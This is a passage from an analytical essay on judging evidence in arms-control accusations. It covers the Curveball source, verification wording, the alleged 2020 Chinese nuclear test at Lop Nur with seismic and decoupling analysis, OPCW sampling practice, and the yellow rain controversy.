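- Intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. One of his CIA critics objected that this showed only that he had been there.
- American contractors found that the laboratory design he described would work. A trained chemical engineer could have described a workable design that nobody had built.
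- Several foreign intelligence services had judged his main account reliable. They were assessing the same man's story.
- UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". This was independent of him, but it showed an interest in the idea and not that Iraq had carried it out.

The best independent evidence contradicted Curveball. Two foreign services pointed out in 2001 that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive satellites. When the CIA was finally able to question him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records also showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA recalled his reports in May 2004.

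There is still dispute over who knew how weak a source Curveball was. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, the German officer who supervised the case said that his service had always told the Americans the account was "not proven". The WMD Commission found that the service had officially stood by Curveball's reporting, while one of its representatives privately warned a CIA official that Curveball might be a fabricator.

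His influence also extended beyond biological weapons. One CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the agency's confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons came from its confidence about the biological ones. Readers of the estimate could not have known that the same man had contributed to both conclusions.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Critics of this method object that nobody knows the real ratios. Secret weapons programmes are rare, so there are few past cases to show how often a certain kind of image or defector turns out to be right. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applies probability diagrams to arms-control inspections, acknowledges that such data are hard to find. A made-up figure can also gain authority as people repeat it, since a minister who hears "75%" may pass it on without the assumptions behind it.

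The objection is a good reason not to publish a single figure as if it had been measured, but a weaker reason not to use the numbers privately, because a verifier that avoids them still makes the same guesses without writing them down. Someone who says that an image "confirms" a report has assumed that few innocent sites look like that. Once the assumption is a number, a colleague can challenge it and sometimes check it by counting. The 2017 paper similarly defends its diagrams on the grounds that diplomats without mathematical training can follow them.

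Putting numbers on the evidence also shows which disagreements matter. In the centrifuge example, the accusation remains more likely than not if the image's ratio drops from 4 to 2, but not if the second item turns out to be a copy. The verifier should therefore trace the origin of the second item before refining the image's ratio. The result also depends on the starting odds. A government that began at 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 4 would end at 12 to 19, or 39%, after accepting the same evidence. Two governments that reach opposite conclusions may agree about every photograph and disagree only about the neighbour's character, which more photographs of that site are unlikely to settle.

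### "Credible", "very likely" and "reasonable grounds"

Verifiers seldom publish probabilities. They use phrases that sound like points on one scale but describe different things.

"Credible" usually describes a report or its source. The October 2002 estimate called Curveball a defector "deemed credible" by the intelligence agencies. According to the WMD Commission, the phrase apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought he was generally reliable. Under the odds rule, even a truly credible report affects only one ratio, so the accusation may still be improbable.

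The IAEA used "very likely" for the Syrian reactor to describe how probable the accusation was given all the evidence, but it attached no figure to the phrase. American intelligence agencies now use a published scale on which "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and a verifier could adopt a similar scale without revealing any source.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a standard for whether evidence is sufficient to support a finding. The OPCW team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria has used it since its first report, which applied it to all the information taken together (OPCW, 2020). The OPCW (2026) calls it the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies, and adds that the team is not a court and cannot make final findings that a state has broken the convention. Because the standard is a minimum, a case at 60% and another at 95% might both meet it. Weighing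 all the evidence together lets investigators notice when two items share an origin, but can make it hard for outsiders to tell which items the finding depends on.

Changes in wording also cause confusion. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, quotes the 2017 UN-backed investigators as "confident" that Syria was responsible for one sarin attack, and the OPCW team in 2020 as having "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings about attacks a few days before that one. The second phrase sounds weaker, but the two phrases come from different bodies and do not show whether the evidence was weaker. Al-Bab, a website on the Middle East, records a similar difference within a single body. The OPCW's fact-finding mission wrote that sarin had "likely" come from a crater in one case, and that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe a toxic chemical had been used in another.

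Governments can exploit the lack of an agreed standard. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2016) required "sufficient" evidence that was credible and reliable. When it blamed the Syrian government for attacks, a senior Russian official, Mikhail Ulyanov, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the Mechanism's evidence was not "incontestable". His complaint that the conclusions relied on witnesses from one side was fair, because those witnesses' errors might share a cause. But no finite likelihood ratio can make a finding certain, so a government that insists on incontestable evidence can reject any finding it dislikes.

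The European Union put the burden of proof on Syria. *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes the EU's complaint in July 2016 that Syria had not provided "sufficient and verifiable evidence" that it had given up its chemical capabilities. This had a legal basis, because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to declare everything they have. But it is a risky way to estimate the probability that a state still has weapons. American analysts had also required Iraq to show that it had no weapons, and by 2002 they would have accepted almost nothing Iraq could have shown them.

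## A case worked through: the alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

In August 1997, eleven months after Russia signed the test ban treaty, seismic stations recorded a small tremor in the Russian Arctic. American agencies had noticed activity at Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya, and officials suspected a secret explosion. The United States protested to Moscow. The tremor was an earthquake, which seismologists outside government used openly available records to locate under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 km from the test site. On the nuclear policy podcast *Conscious Decoupling*, Lewis and Stein recall the protest as humiliating.

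The location was enough to clear Russia, because countries don't dig test shafts under the open sea. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test, citing a signal several times weaker than the one in the Russian case. Only one station recorded it well, so seismologists cannot locate its source precisely, and the dispute is still open.

### What the United States alleged

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by "decoupling", firing a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shaking. According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty.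 In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

DiNanno also spoke of "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but he was describing tests that China was preparing, and he gave no yield for June 2020. Jeffrey Lewis, speaking on the podcast before any details were public, thought the wording implied that the source was an informant or an intercepted message, because a seismometer cannot record what yield the designers intended.

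Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Station PS23 in the CTBTO's network, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. The station is about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He would not tell Brumfiel whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

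Six days later, in Geneva, Yeaw called the event a "probable explosion", according to a briefing paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP (2026)). This claim was weaker and closer to what the seismic record can support. He based it on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, as IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reports, and acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments.

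### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction at once. This mainly produces compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves that move the ground from side to side. Compressional waves travel faster and reach a station first, so an analyst can measure the two separately and divide one by the other:

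ratio = size of compressional waves ÷ size of shear waves

A high ratio suggests an explosion. The analyst has to compare it with the ratios of known events in the same region, because the rock along the way weakens the two kinds of wave by different amounts.

The weakness of this test is that an earthquake does not send out shear waves equally in all directions. A station located where they are faint will record a high ratio from an ordinary earthquake. Analysts can average out this effect with stations on several sides, but not with a single station.

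Another method uses the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface. A shallow earthquake produces much larger surface waves than an explosion of the same magnitude, when magnitude is measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) applied this method to recordings made in Norway of events near Lop Nur. They could easily separate a large Chinese test in May 1992 from an earthquake of similar magnitude, and they identified another test in October 1993. They could not classify one aftershock because the main earthquake was still disturbing the record an hour later. The method probably can't classify an event of magnitude 2.75 from 720 km away either, because its surface waves would be too small to stand out from the background.

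Seismologists also compare the whole shape of a tremor's seismic record with the records of earlier events nearby. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 tremor close to the Chinese test site resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past tests. Rudaw reports that the CTBTO similarly concluded that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024, which social media users had called secret tests, were earthquakes.

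Analysts had a much stronger signal in the 2022 case. Ground motion increases tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so the 2022 tremor shook the ground about 110 times as strongly as the 2020 event. The ten Chinese tests of 1990–96 measured between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the weakest was about 140 times as strong as the 2020 event.

### Firing in a cavity

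A device that explodes while packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, transferring much of its energy to the ground. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it puts less pressure on them. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the seismic waves are much smaller.

During the Cold War, the physicist Albert Latter calculated that this would give a reduction of about a hundredfold. The United States then fired a nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and measured a 70-fold reduction. The usual estimate for hard rock is 20 to 40. Lewis, who teaches this problem with Lop Nur as the example, says that almost no data support such figures and that the muffling varies with frequency.

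The first step in estimating the yield is to convert magnitude to an apparent yield, meaning the yield the event would have had without muffling. Lewis gives two reference points, 100 tons of TNT for magnitude 3.8 and one ton for magnitude 2.2. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, so a line through those points is

magnitude ≈ 2.2 + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield in tons)

and a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, according to SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. Ben Dando, the head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, told Brumfiel it might be tens of tons.

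If the device was in a good cavity in rock, the State Department's figure gives

10 tons × 20 = 200 tons, and 10 tons × 40 = 400 tons

The table shows how much the answer changes with the assumptions. The factor of 5 to 10 for a long, tunnel-like cavity comes from experiments with chemical explosives that Kitov (2026) cites in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

| Apparent yield | Tunnel-shaped cavity (× 5–10) | Round cavity in rock (× 20–40) | Round cavity in salt (× 70) |
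|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | 25–50 tons | 100–200 tons | 350 tons |
| 10 tons | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons | 700 tons |
| 30 tons | 150–300 tons | 600–1,200 tons | 2,100 tons |

The CTBTO's detection threshold of about 500 tons applies to an explosion's apparent yield, as recorded by its network. If the alleged 400-ton test was muffled, its apparent yield would have been about 10 tons, one-fiftieth of the threshold. A muffled explosion would have to be more than 10,000 tons to look like 500.

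SWP also argues that 200 to 400 tons is too much for the chemical explosions the treaty allows in weapons experiments, and therefore suggests a nuclear explosion. The argument is circular, because the estimate depends on a multiplier that assumes a hidden test in a cavity. Without that assumption, about 10 tons of ordinary explosive could have produced the same signal. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, suggested "only a few to several tons" in Stone's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (*Science*, 2026).

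Sources also disagree about whether the cavity would have been in salt or hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), call the area suited to decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake. The Arms Control Association points out that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Its argument looks stronger, because the crust of a dry lake is very different from a thick body of salt like the Mississippi dome, and the tunnels run into hills. The type of rock also affects what might have leaked out. Kitov notes that radioactive vapour can escape through cracks in hard rock, while thick salt can seal it in.

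A cavity is also hard to hide. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a 1,000-ton explosion, or a volume of some 33,500 cubic metres. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so a 400-ton explosion needs about 13,400 cubic metres. Digging that out means removing roughly 36,000 tonnes of rock, or 1,800 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. Lewis thinks a state would almost have to reuse a cavity from an earlier nuclear test, because the digging would be visible to satellites. He adds, however, that China has dug some new cavities.

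### What outsiders found

On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO reported no event consistent with a test, a statement China cited in its defence. It added that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, once journalists could ask about an exact minute, the CTBTO reported "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart at 09:18. It said they were far below the 500-ton level and that it could not tell their cause from these data alone. The statements are compatible if the first referred only to explosions big enough for the network to identify. But many readers would have taken the first statement as clearing China, which the second does not do.

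Searches of open earthquake catalogues missed a signal that the CTBTO later confirmed. Lewis searched them before the hour of the alleged test was public and found no sign of a test, according to Michigan Public (2026). He had estimated that regional networks would detect anything above about magnitude 2.2 at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez also searched and found only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away. Kitov's analysis suggests the searches failed because the catalogues omit many small events. Even the CTBTO's own reviewed catalogue, which lists more than 5,000 events in the wider region between 2003 and 2025, is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

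In a statement on 19 February, quoted by the Arms Control Association, NORSAR reported a small event at 09:18 from the Lop Nur region, though it could not determine the exact location. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion, but NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the data come from only one high-quality station. It said in effect that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and Dando told Brumfiel the same. This is the most informative independent check so far, because NORSAR examined the right signal and found the feature that would be expected if the American claim were true. The finding somewhat raises the odds that the event was an explosion, but it raises the odds of a nuclear test much less, because chemical explosions also produce this pattern.

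Kitov tried to recover events that the normal processing had missed. His method, waveform cross-correlation, slides the record of a known event (the template) along a new record and measures how well the shapes match at each moment:

match = Σ(record × template) ÷ √(Σ record² × Σ template²)

The result is 1 for an identical shape, however faint, and near 0 for unrelated noise. The method can therefore find signals too weak for an ordinary detector, which responds only to a jump in energy. Kitov used 76 templates. He searched three days of data because the news reports he relied on gave a date without a time zone. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. About 20 of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. He attributed most of the events to mining and other industry.

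He found no event at 09:18, but this is weak evidence against a test. His templates came from the years after 2003, so none was a Chinese nuclear explosion. A template also finds only events close to its own source, within several kilometres when the station is fairly near, so 76 of them cannot cover a search area about the size of France. A better search would use China's known tests as templates wherever a station that recorded them is still running. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004) gives precise locations for 19 of those tests. Two specialists at an American weapons laboratory, quoted by the Arms Control Association, think such templates could reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

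Kitov's count also allows a rough estimate, which he did not make, of how likely a small tremor near Lop Nur is on a chosen day. If his 30 events were spread evenly, there would be one within 100 km of the test site about every two days, and about a 40% chance of at least one on any given day. The real chance is probably lower, because his events cluster at mines and faults elsewhere in the region. The same calculation gives about 2% for a particular hour. If intelligence gave American analysts only the date before they opened the seismic record, they could well have found a tremor by luck. Coincidence would be hard to believe if it also gave the hour, but the US government has not said whether it did.

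Satellite images added very little evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that the test could have been elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel without leaving a visible mark. A small, deep explosion designed to leave the cavity intact should not disturb the surface, so the images would probably look the same whether or not the test happened. Images of waste rock from the years before 2020 would be more useful, since China would have had to put the rock dug out of any new cavity somewhere.

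Later images do show new tunnels, drilling rigs and more housing at Lop Nur. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told Stone that two recent shafts were "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. SWP notes, however, that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites, where it could equally be for permitted experiments. A shaft dug after 2020 is also weak evidence of what happened in June of that year.

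### One event or two?

Yeaw called the event a "singular explosion", and later a "single fire explosion". The second phrase is an argument against a mining blast, because mines usually fire rows of charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a pattern in the record. The CTBTO, however, reported two events. Steven Gibbons, the seismologist who studied the 2022 tremor, found an earlier signal in the trace the Americans had published. It came from a similar direction, about 10 seconds before the one they had labelled as the explosion. *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, on Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes his post.

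SWP accepts that there were two signals and reads the second as the cavity collapsing after the explosion. That is possible but does not fit the American version well. On that reading, the trace that the Americans compared with past earthquakes was lined up on the collapse, not the explosion. Muffling also depends on cavity walls strong enough to hold the pressure, so a collapse within 12 seconds would suggest that the cavity was poorly suited to muffling. In that case the muffling factor of 20 to 40, which SWP treats as a minimum, would be too high.

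The CTBTO's coordinates create another difficulty because the two points are about 59 km apart, and no single cavity could produce events at both. Both points are also roughly 870 km from Makanchi, about 150 km further than the test site is. If the coordinates are exact, neither event was at the tunnels. But the CTBTO gave them only as points "in the vicinity", and a location from one station can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres. The analyst has to estimate distance from the time between the compressional and shear waves, and direction from small timing differences across the instruments. Two ordinary earthquakes in quick succession would also explain the record. The government could help by publishing how it chose between these readings.

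### China's denial, and its silence

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he made the accusation. A motive to accuse China is a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't change the data recorded by the station in Kazakhstan.

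SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, but argues that Beijing has offered no convincing explanation and that, if it goes on failing to respond openly, there would be "strong grounds" for concluding that the event was a secret test. This reasoning holds only if an innocent China would be much more likely to open up than a guilty one. But China has long kept its nuclear programme secret, and it turned down an invitation from the Biden administration to send observers to the American test site in Nevada, so it would probably say little whether or not it had tested. American analysts made a similar mistake with Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes.

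The argument would be stronger if China refused a specific request that it could grant at little risk. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that Chinese seismologists "surely" have detailed records from 22 June 2020, since the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network. The network is mostly closed to outsiders, so a refusal to share those records would still have an innocent explanation. That explanation would be less convincing, though, because earthquake records from a single afternoon would reveal little about Chinese weapons.

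The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) notes that members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed the Biden-era assessments. It infers that the agencies were highly confident in them. This is weak evidence, because the members presumably saw only the agencies' own summary.

China's motive should have some influence on the starting odds that it tested. It has carried out 45 tests, many with poor instruments, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and it is building new warheads. Small tests could check that a warhead will not go off in an accident, or supply data for computer models. Rodgers and Bermudez add that a safety experiment might have produced a nuclear yield by mistake, as some American ones did in the 1950s. These considerations make secret testing plausible in general, but they don't show whether China tested that afternoon.

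### Sensors, visits and a blast in Nevada

The United States and China have since begun quiet discussions of China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 25 September quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中美据报私下探讨核武问题 消息指双方下月继续跟进* that officials met on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Morocco. Experts have proposed placing seismic sensors in or around test sites, or radiation detectors inside them. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT might adopt these measures, which would avoid singling out China and would also cover Russia.

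In early October, Scripps News carried a CNN report that the two sides had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. A source said Chinese officials were the first to raise the idea, suggesting visits to laboratories, and that the United States was open to discussing test sites. Former American officials disagreed over whether the offer was serious or meant to improve the mood before a summit. The administration was also preparing a proposal to verify that no country is conducting low-yield tests, which it might share with the other nuclear powers by the end of the year.

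Visits and sensors would help with future accusations more than with this one. A seismometer a few kilometres from a tunnel would clearly record a muffled explosion of a few tons, and its owner could compare the result with China's account at once. But a seismometer installed now cannot provide data from 2020, and a visitor to a tunnel might see nothing unusual six years later.

On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to practise detecting decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The charge was 16 tons, and an agency spokesperson told CNN that the experiment was the second in a series designed to mimic the alleged Chinese test. The scientists also released radioactive tracers, which can show how gas escapes from the tunnel. Such experiments can supply some of the missing data on decoupling in rock,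 which could narrow the wide ranges in the table. But if decoupling weakens the signal 20 to 40 times, the 16-ton charge would look like less than one ton, so its signal should be several times weaker than the one recorded at Makanchi. Rock at the Nevada and Chinese sites may also behave differently.

The experiment also carries a political risk. Lewis said Russia and China could easily mistake earlier ones in Nevada for evasive nuclear tests, even though the United States had announced them in advance. If China had set off a similar chemical charge unannounced in June 2020, it could have produced much the same evidence that Washington now uses against it.

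### What would settle it

Chinese seismic records would help most quickly. Data from several stations around Lop Nur would establish the location and depth of each event, and whether the shear waves were weak in every direction or only towards Kazakhstan. A depth of ten kilometres would rule out a nuclear test, because nobody can put a device that deep. The first movement of the ground would also test whether an event was a collapse, since an explosion pushes the ground away and a collapse pulls it in. Outsiders would want to check the Chinese records for tampering by comparing them with the Makanchi record. Even if the records showed a shallow explosion at the test site, they would not show that it was nuclear.

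The United States could say whether it knew the hour in advance, and whether it has evidence of a different kind. Stone's examples of such evidence are pictures of a containment vessel before installation, overheard conversations among weapons scientists, and radioactive particles collected by American aircraft. Particles would be the most valuable, because a chemical explosion cannot make fresh fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms). The United States has not said that it has a laboratory result showing them, but it could probably release one without revealing much, since its aircraft are known to collect air samples.

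If inspectors reached the site, they could look for the cavity with instruments that measure gravity, electrical resistance and the passage of seismic waves. Finding an empty cavity would support only part of the accusation. To show what happened inside, they would have to drill into it and sample the rock. The radioactive gases that inspectors normally look for decay within days or weeks and are now gone, but some solid fission products last longer. Ruthenium-106, for instance, has a half-life of about a year. About 1% of the ruthenium-106 from an explosion in 2020 would remain at the end of 2026, compared with about a billionth from tests before the 1996 moratorium. Measurable ruthenium-106 in the rock would therefore be very hard to explain without a recent chain reaction. The IAEA used a similar method to date North Korea's plutonium.

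An on-site inspection would need China's invitation because the test ban treaty is not yet in force. Lewis argues that China would let inspectors in to save the treaty if it were innocent, and that a refusal would show it had tested. He may be too confident, since an innocent state could also keep inspectors out to protect lawful weapons experiments in neighbouring tunnels.

Proof of a chain reaction might not settle whether China broke the treaty. The Arms Control Association says the treaty's negotiators all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. But the text does not define an explosion, and Lewis told Michigan Public that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. China could not plausibly use that defence for a test of 200 to 400 tons, but it might if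 the true yield was a few tons or less. The size of the cavity would therefore matter to the legal question too.

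## Accusations of chemical and biological weapons

The seismic record from Makanchi will be as good in twenty years as it is today, but evidence of a chemical attack may last only days or weeks. Much of that evidence is in the bodies and memories of people fleeing a war. Verifiers often have to rely on samples, photographs and accounts collected by other people, many of whom support one side.

### What an attack leaves behind

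Sarin, a nerve agent, breaks down quickly in the open, but one of its breakdown products has almost no other source and lasts much longer. Sarin also binds to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can find it for several weeks. Chlorine is much harder to trace because it reacts to form chloride, which is also in table salt. Chlorine also evaporates quickly in hot weather, according to Anneleen van der Meer, a chemical weapons researcher interviewed in allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* (2026). Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades, but the disease also occurs naturally in livestock, so finding spores does not prove that anyone released them.

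A negative test can mean very little. After an alleged attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, laboratories found no relevant chemicals in samples from the victims' bodies. An OPCW inspector reportedly used this result to rule out chlorine. Al-Bab (2019) objects that the laboratories were looking mainly for sarin, and that no practical test for chlorine exposure in people existed at the time. The result would have been the same whether or not chlorine was used, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.

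### Samples that somebody else collected

A laboratory can show that a bag of soil contains sarin, but not where the soil came from or whether somebody added the sarin later. As with documents, verifiers have to trace the sample's custody, in this case from the site to the laboratory.

When the OPCW investigates an alleged attack, its own inspectors normally must take the samples, according to its *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. They divide each sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, and the inspectors test two on site and keep five in reserve. If more analysis is needed, the OPCW sends portions to at least two independent laboratories. The state can test its own portion if it doubts the result.

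Inspectors often cannot reach a site during a war. In April 2017 a suspected sarin attack killed many people in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town outside government control, and the OPCW's fact-finding mission judged a visit too dangerous. According to its report, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017), the mission accepted samples collected by other people but asked for photographs, video and testimony showing how they were collected. It ranked evidence as primary, secondary or tertiary, partly by how many people had handled it. It acknowledged that it could not fully verify the custody of these samples before it received them.

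The mission based its main finding on evidence it had controlled from the start. Its members attended the autopsies of three victims in a neighbouring country the day after the attack. They also watched medical staff draw blood from ten patients into the mission's own vials, and seven tested positive. Soil and clothing from the town arrived on 13 April, nine days after the attack. The mission called the evidence from the victims' and patients' bodies "incontrovertible". It showed that they had been exposed to sarin or something like it, but not who had released it, a question outside the mission's mandate.

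The Syrian government also handed over samples, which its own research centre had already analysed. These were useful because a rescue worker trying to frame the government could have tampered with the opposition's samples, but probably not with the government's.

Early samples taken by others may still be better than late samples taken by inspectors. The OPCW (2017) compared the two in a later report. A rescuer who collects soil on the first day may keep poor records, but the soil still contains the chemical. Even an inspector who documents every step may find nothing after several months. In Douma, the OPCW (2018) had both kinds of sample. Its team collected environmental samples in the town with Syrian officials present and received others in a neighbouring country.

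Russia and other critics of the OPCW's findings have objected that some samples came from the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas, months after the alleged attacks. This is a good reason to give those samples less weight, but if verifiers excluded every sample their own staff did not collect, a government could escape a finding by keeping inspectors out.

### Videos, wreckage and witnesses

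The OPCW has become stricter with digital files. The Khan Shaykhun mission did not examine the metadata (the hidden record of when and how a file was made) of files from witnesses. The team that identifies those responsible for attacks checked both the metadata and the location of videos for its January 2026 report on Kafr Zeita, another Syrian town.

That report shows how the OPCW combines weak kinds of evidence. Witnesses alleged that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital on 1 October 2016. The team assessed 53 witness statements, more than 15,600 files and data from 13 samples. OPCW interviewers typically let witnesses tell their story freely before asking follow-up questions, which reduces the risk of suggesting an answer. Translators then check the full transcripts for interpreting mistakes.

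The team also tested the former Syrian government's suggestion that such attacks were staged. The government's opponents might have placed an old cylinder at the site and released gas another way, or used an empty cylinder and actors. The cylinder was in OPCW storage, so laboratories could examine the rust inside it, the loss of zinc from its brass valve, and a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint. The paint marker is especially useful because ordinary salt can also leave chloride on metal.

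Ballistics specialists then simulated more than 40,000 falls to find which matched the damage. The cylinder could have fallen from a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane no higher than 150 metres. The terrain would have forced an aeroplane onto a flight path that did not match the witnesses' accounts. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and the opposition had no crewed aircraft.

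The weakest part of the evidence is the cylinder's early history, because the OPCW received it more than six months after the incident. The team therefore needed videos and witnesses to connect the cylinder to that day. The team eventually found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it. Syria's new authorities gave the team documents and access to the country in 2025, but by then the team expected to learn little from visiting the site.

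### Yellow rain

The best-known failure of this kind of investigation began on 13 September 1981, when US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. A State Department report to Congress the following March accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Laos and Vietnam, and of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. It attributed more than 10,000 deaths to the attacks.

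Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, after which people vomited, bled and died. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found that they carried three trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. Haig said the levels were abnormally high and that the toxins were not native to the region.

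Mirocha later reported trichothecenes in several more samples, including blood and urine from alleged victims. Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, found them, along with a man-made compound, in a sample supplied by ABC News. But refugees and resistance fighters had collected much of the material, so its chain of custody was poor. Nobody had first established how often leaves or people from villages that had not been attacked would test positive, so it was unknown how strongly a positive test pointed to an attack.

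Other laboratories could not repeat the findings. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples without confirming trichothecenes in any, and Britain's laboratory at Porton Down found none. Supporters of the accusation replied that the toxins could have decayed or that the other laboratories' methods were less sensitive. Either could explain one negative result, but many negative results made the few positive ones look more like contamination or error.

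Scientists had meanwhile noticed that the yellow spots were largely pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added it to carry the poison into people's airways. The claim could be tested because pollen collected from bees for sale still has its contents, while pollen that bees have digested is mostly empty. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reported the results in *Yellow rain: a palynological analysis* (1984). The pollen came from plants that grow in Southeast Asia, and many of the grains were hollow.

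Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, recognised the spots as bee faeces. He and Meselson travelled to Thailand with a local bee specialist in 1984 and found that colonies of giant honeybees leave their nests together to defecate. The bees fly high enough that people below can miss them, and the team itself was caught in one of these yellow showers. Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and two colleagues described the work in *Yellow Rain* (*Scientific American*, 1985). Chinese villagers had also reported a yellow rain in 1976, which Chinese scientists had traced to bees.

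Bees explained the yellow spots, but the evidence for deaths from an attack came from refugees' accounts, which an American government team in Thailand checked between 1983 and 1985. *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), by Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson, described the team's findings from declassified records. Some people whom earlier interviewers had recorded as eyewitnesses told the team they had only heard about an attack. The earlier interviewers had also sought out people with stories of gas and asked them leading questions. Many Hmong had fallen ill and died while fleeing through the forest, and a truthful witness could easily have connected an illness with yellow spots that appeared at about the same time.

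The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and some people still believe it. Eng Yang, a Hmong refugee, told the American radio programme *Radiolab* in 2012 that his people knew bees well and would not have mistaken their droppings for a weapon. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed a large body of declassified material in *Can an attribution assessment be made for yellow rain?* (2007) and concluded that it strongly supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used, although they could not make a definitive judgement.

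The argument for the accusations is strongest for the broader claim that someone used some harmful chemical, such as a riot-control agent, in at least a few attacks. The bee evidence cannot exclude that possibility. The argument is much weaker for Haig's claim about Soviet toxins, which depended on laboratory results that others could not reproduce. Investigators also never recovered a munition containing the toxins, despite years of searching and many alleged attacks.

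### Sverdlovsk

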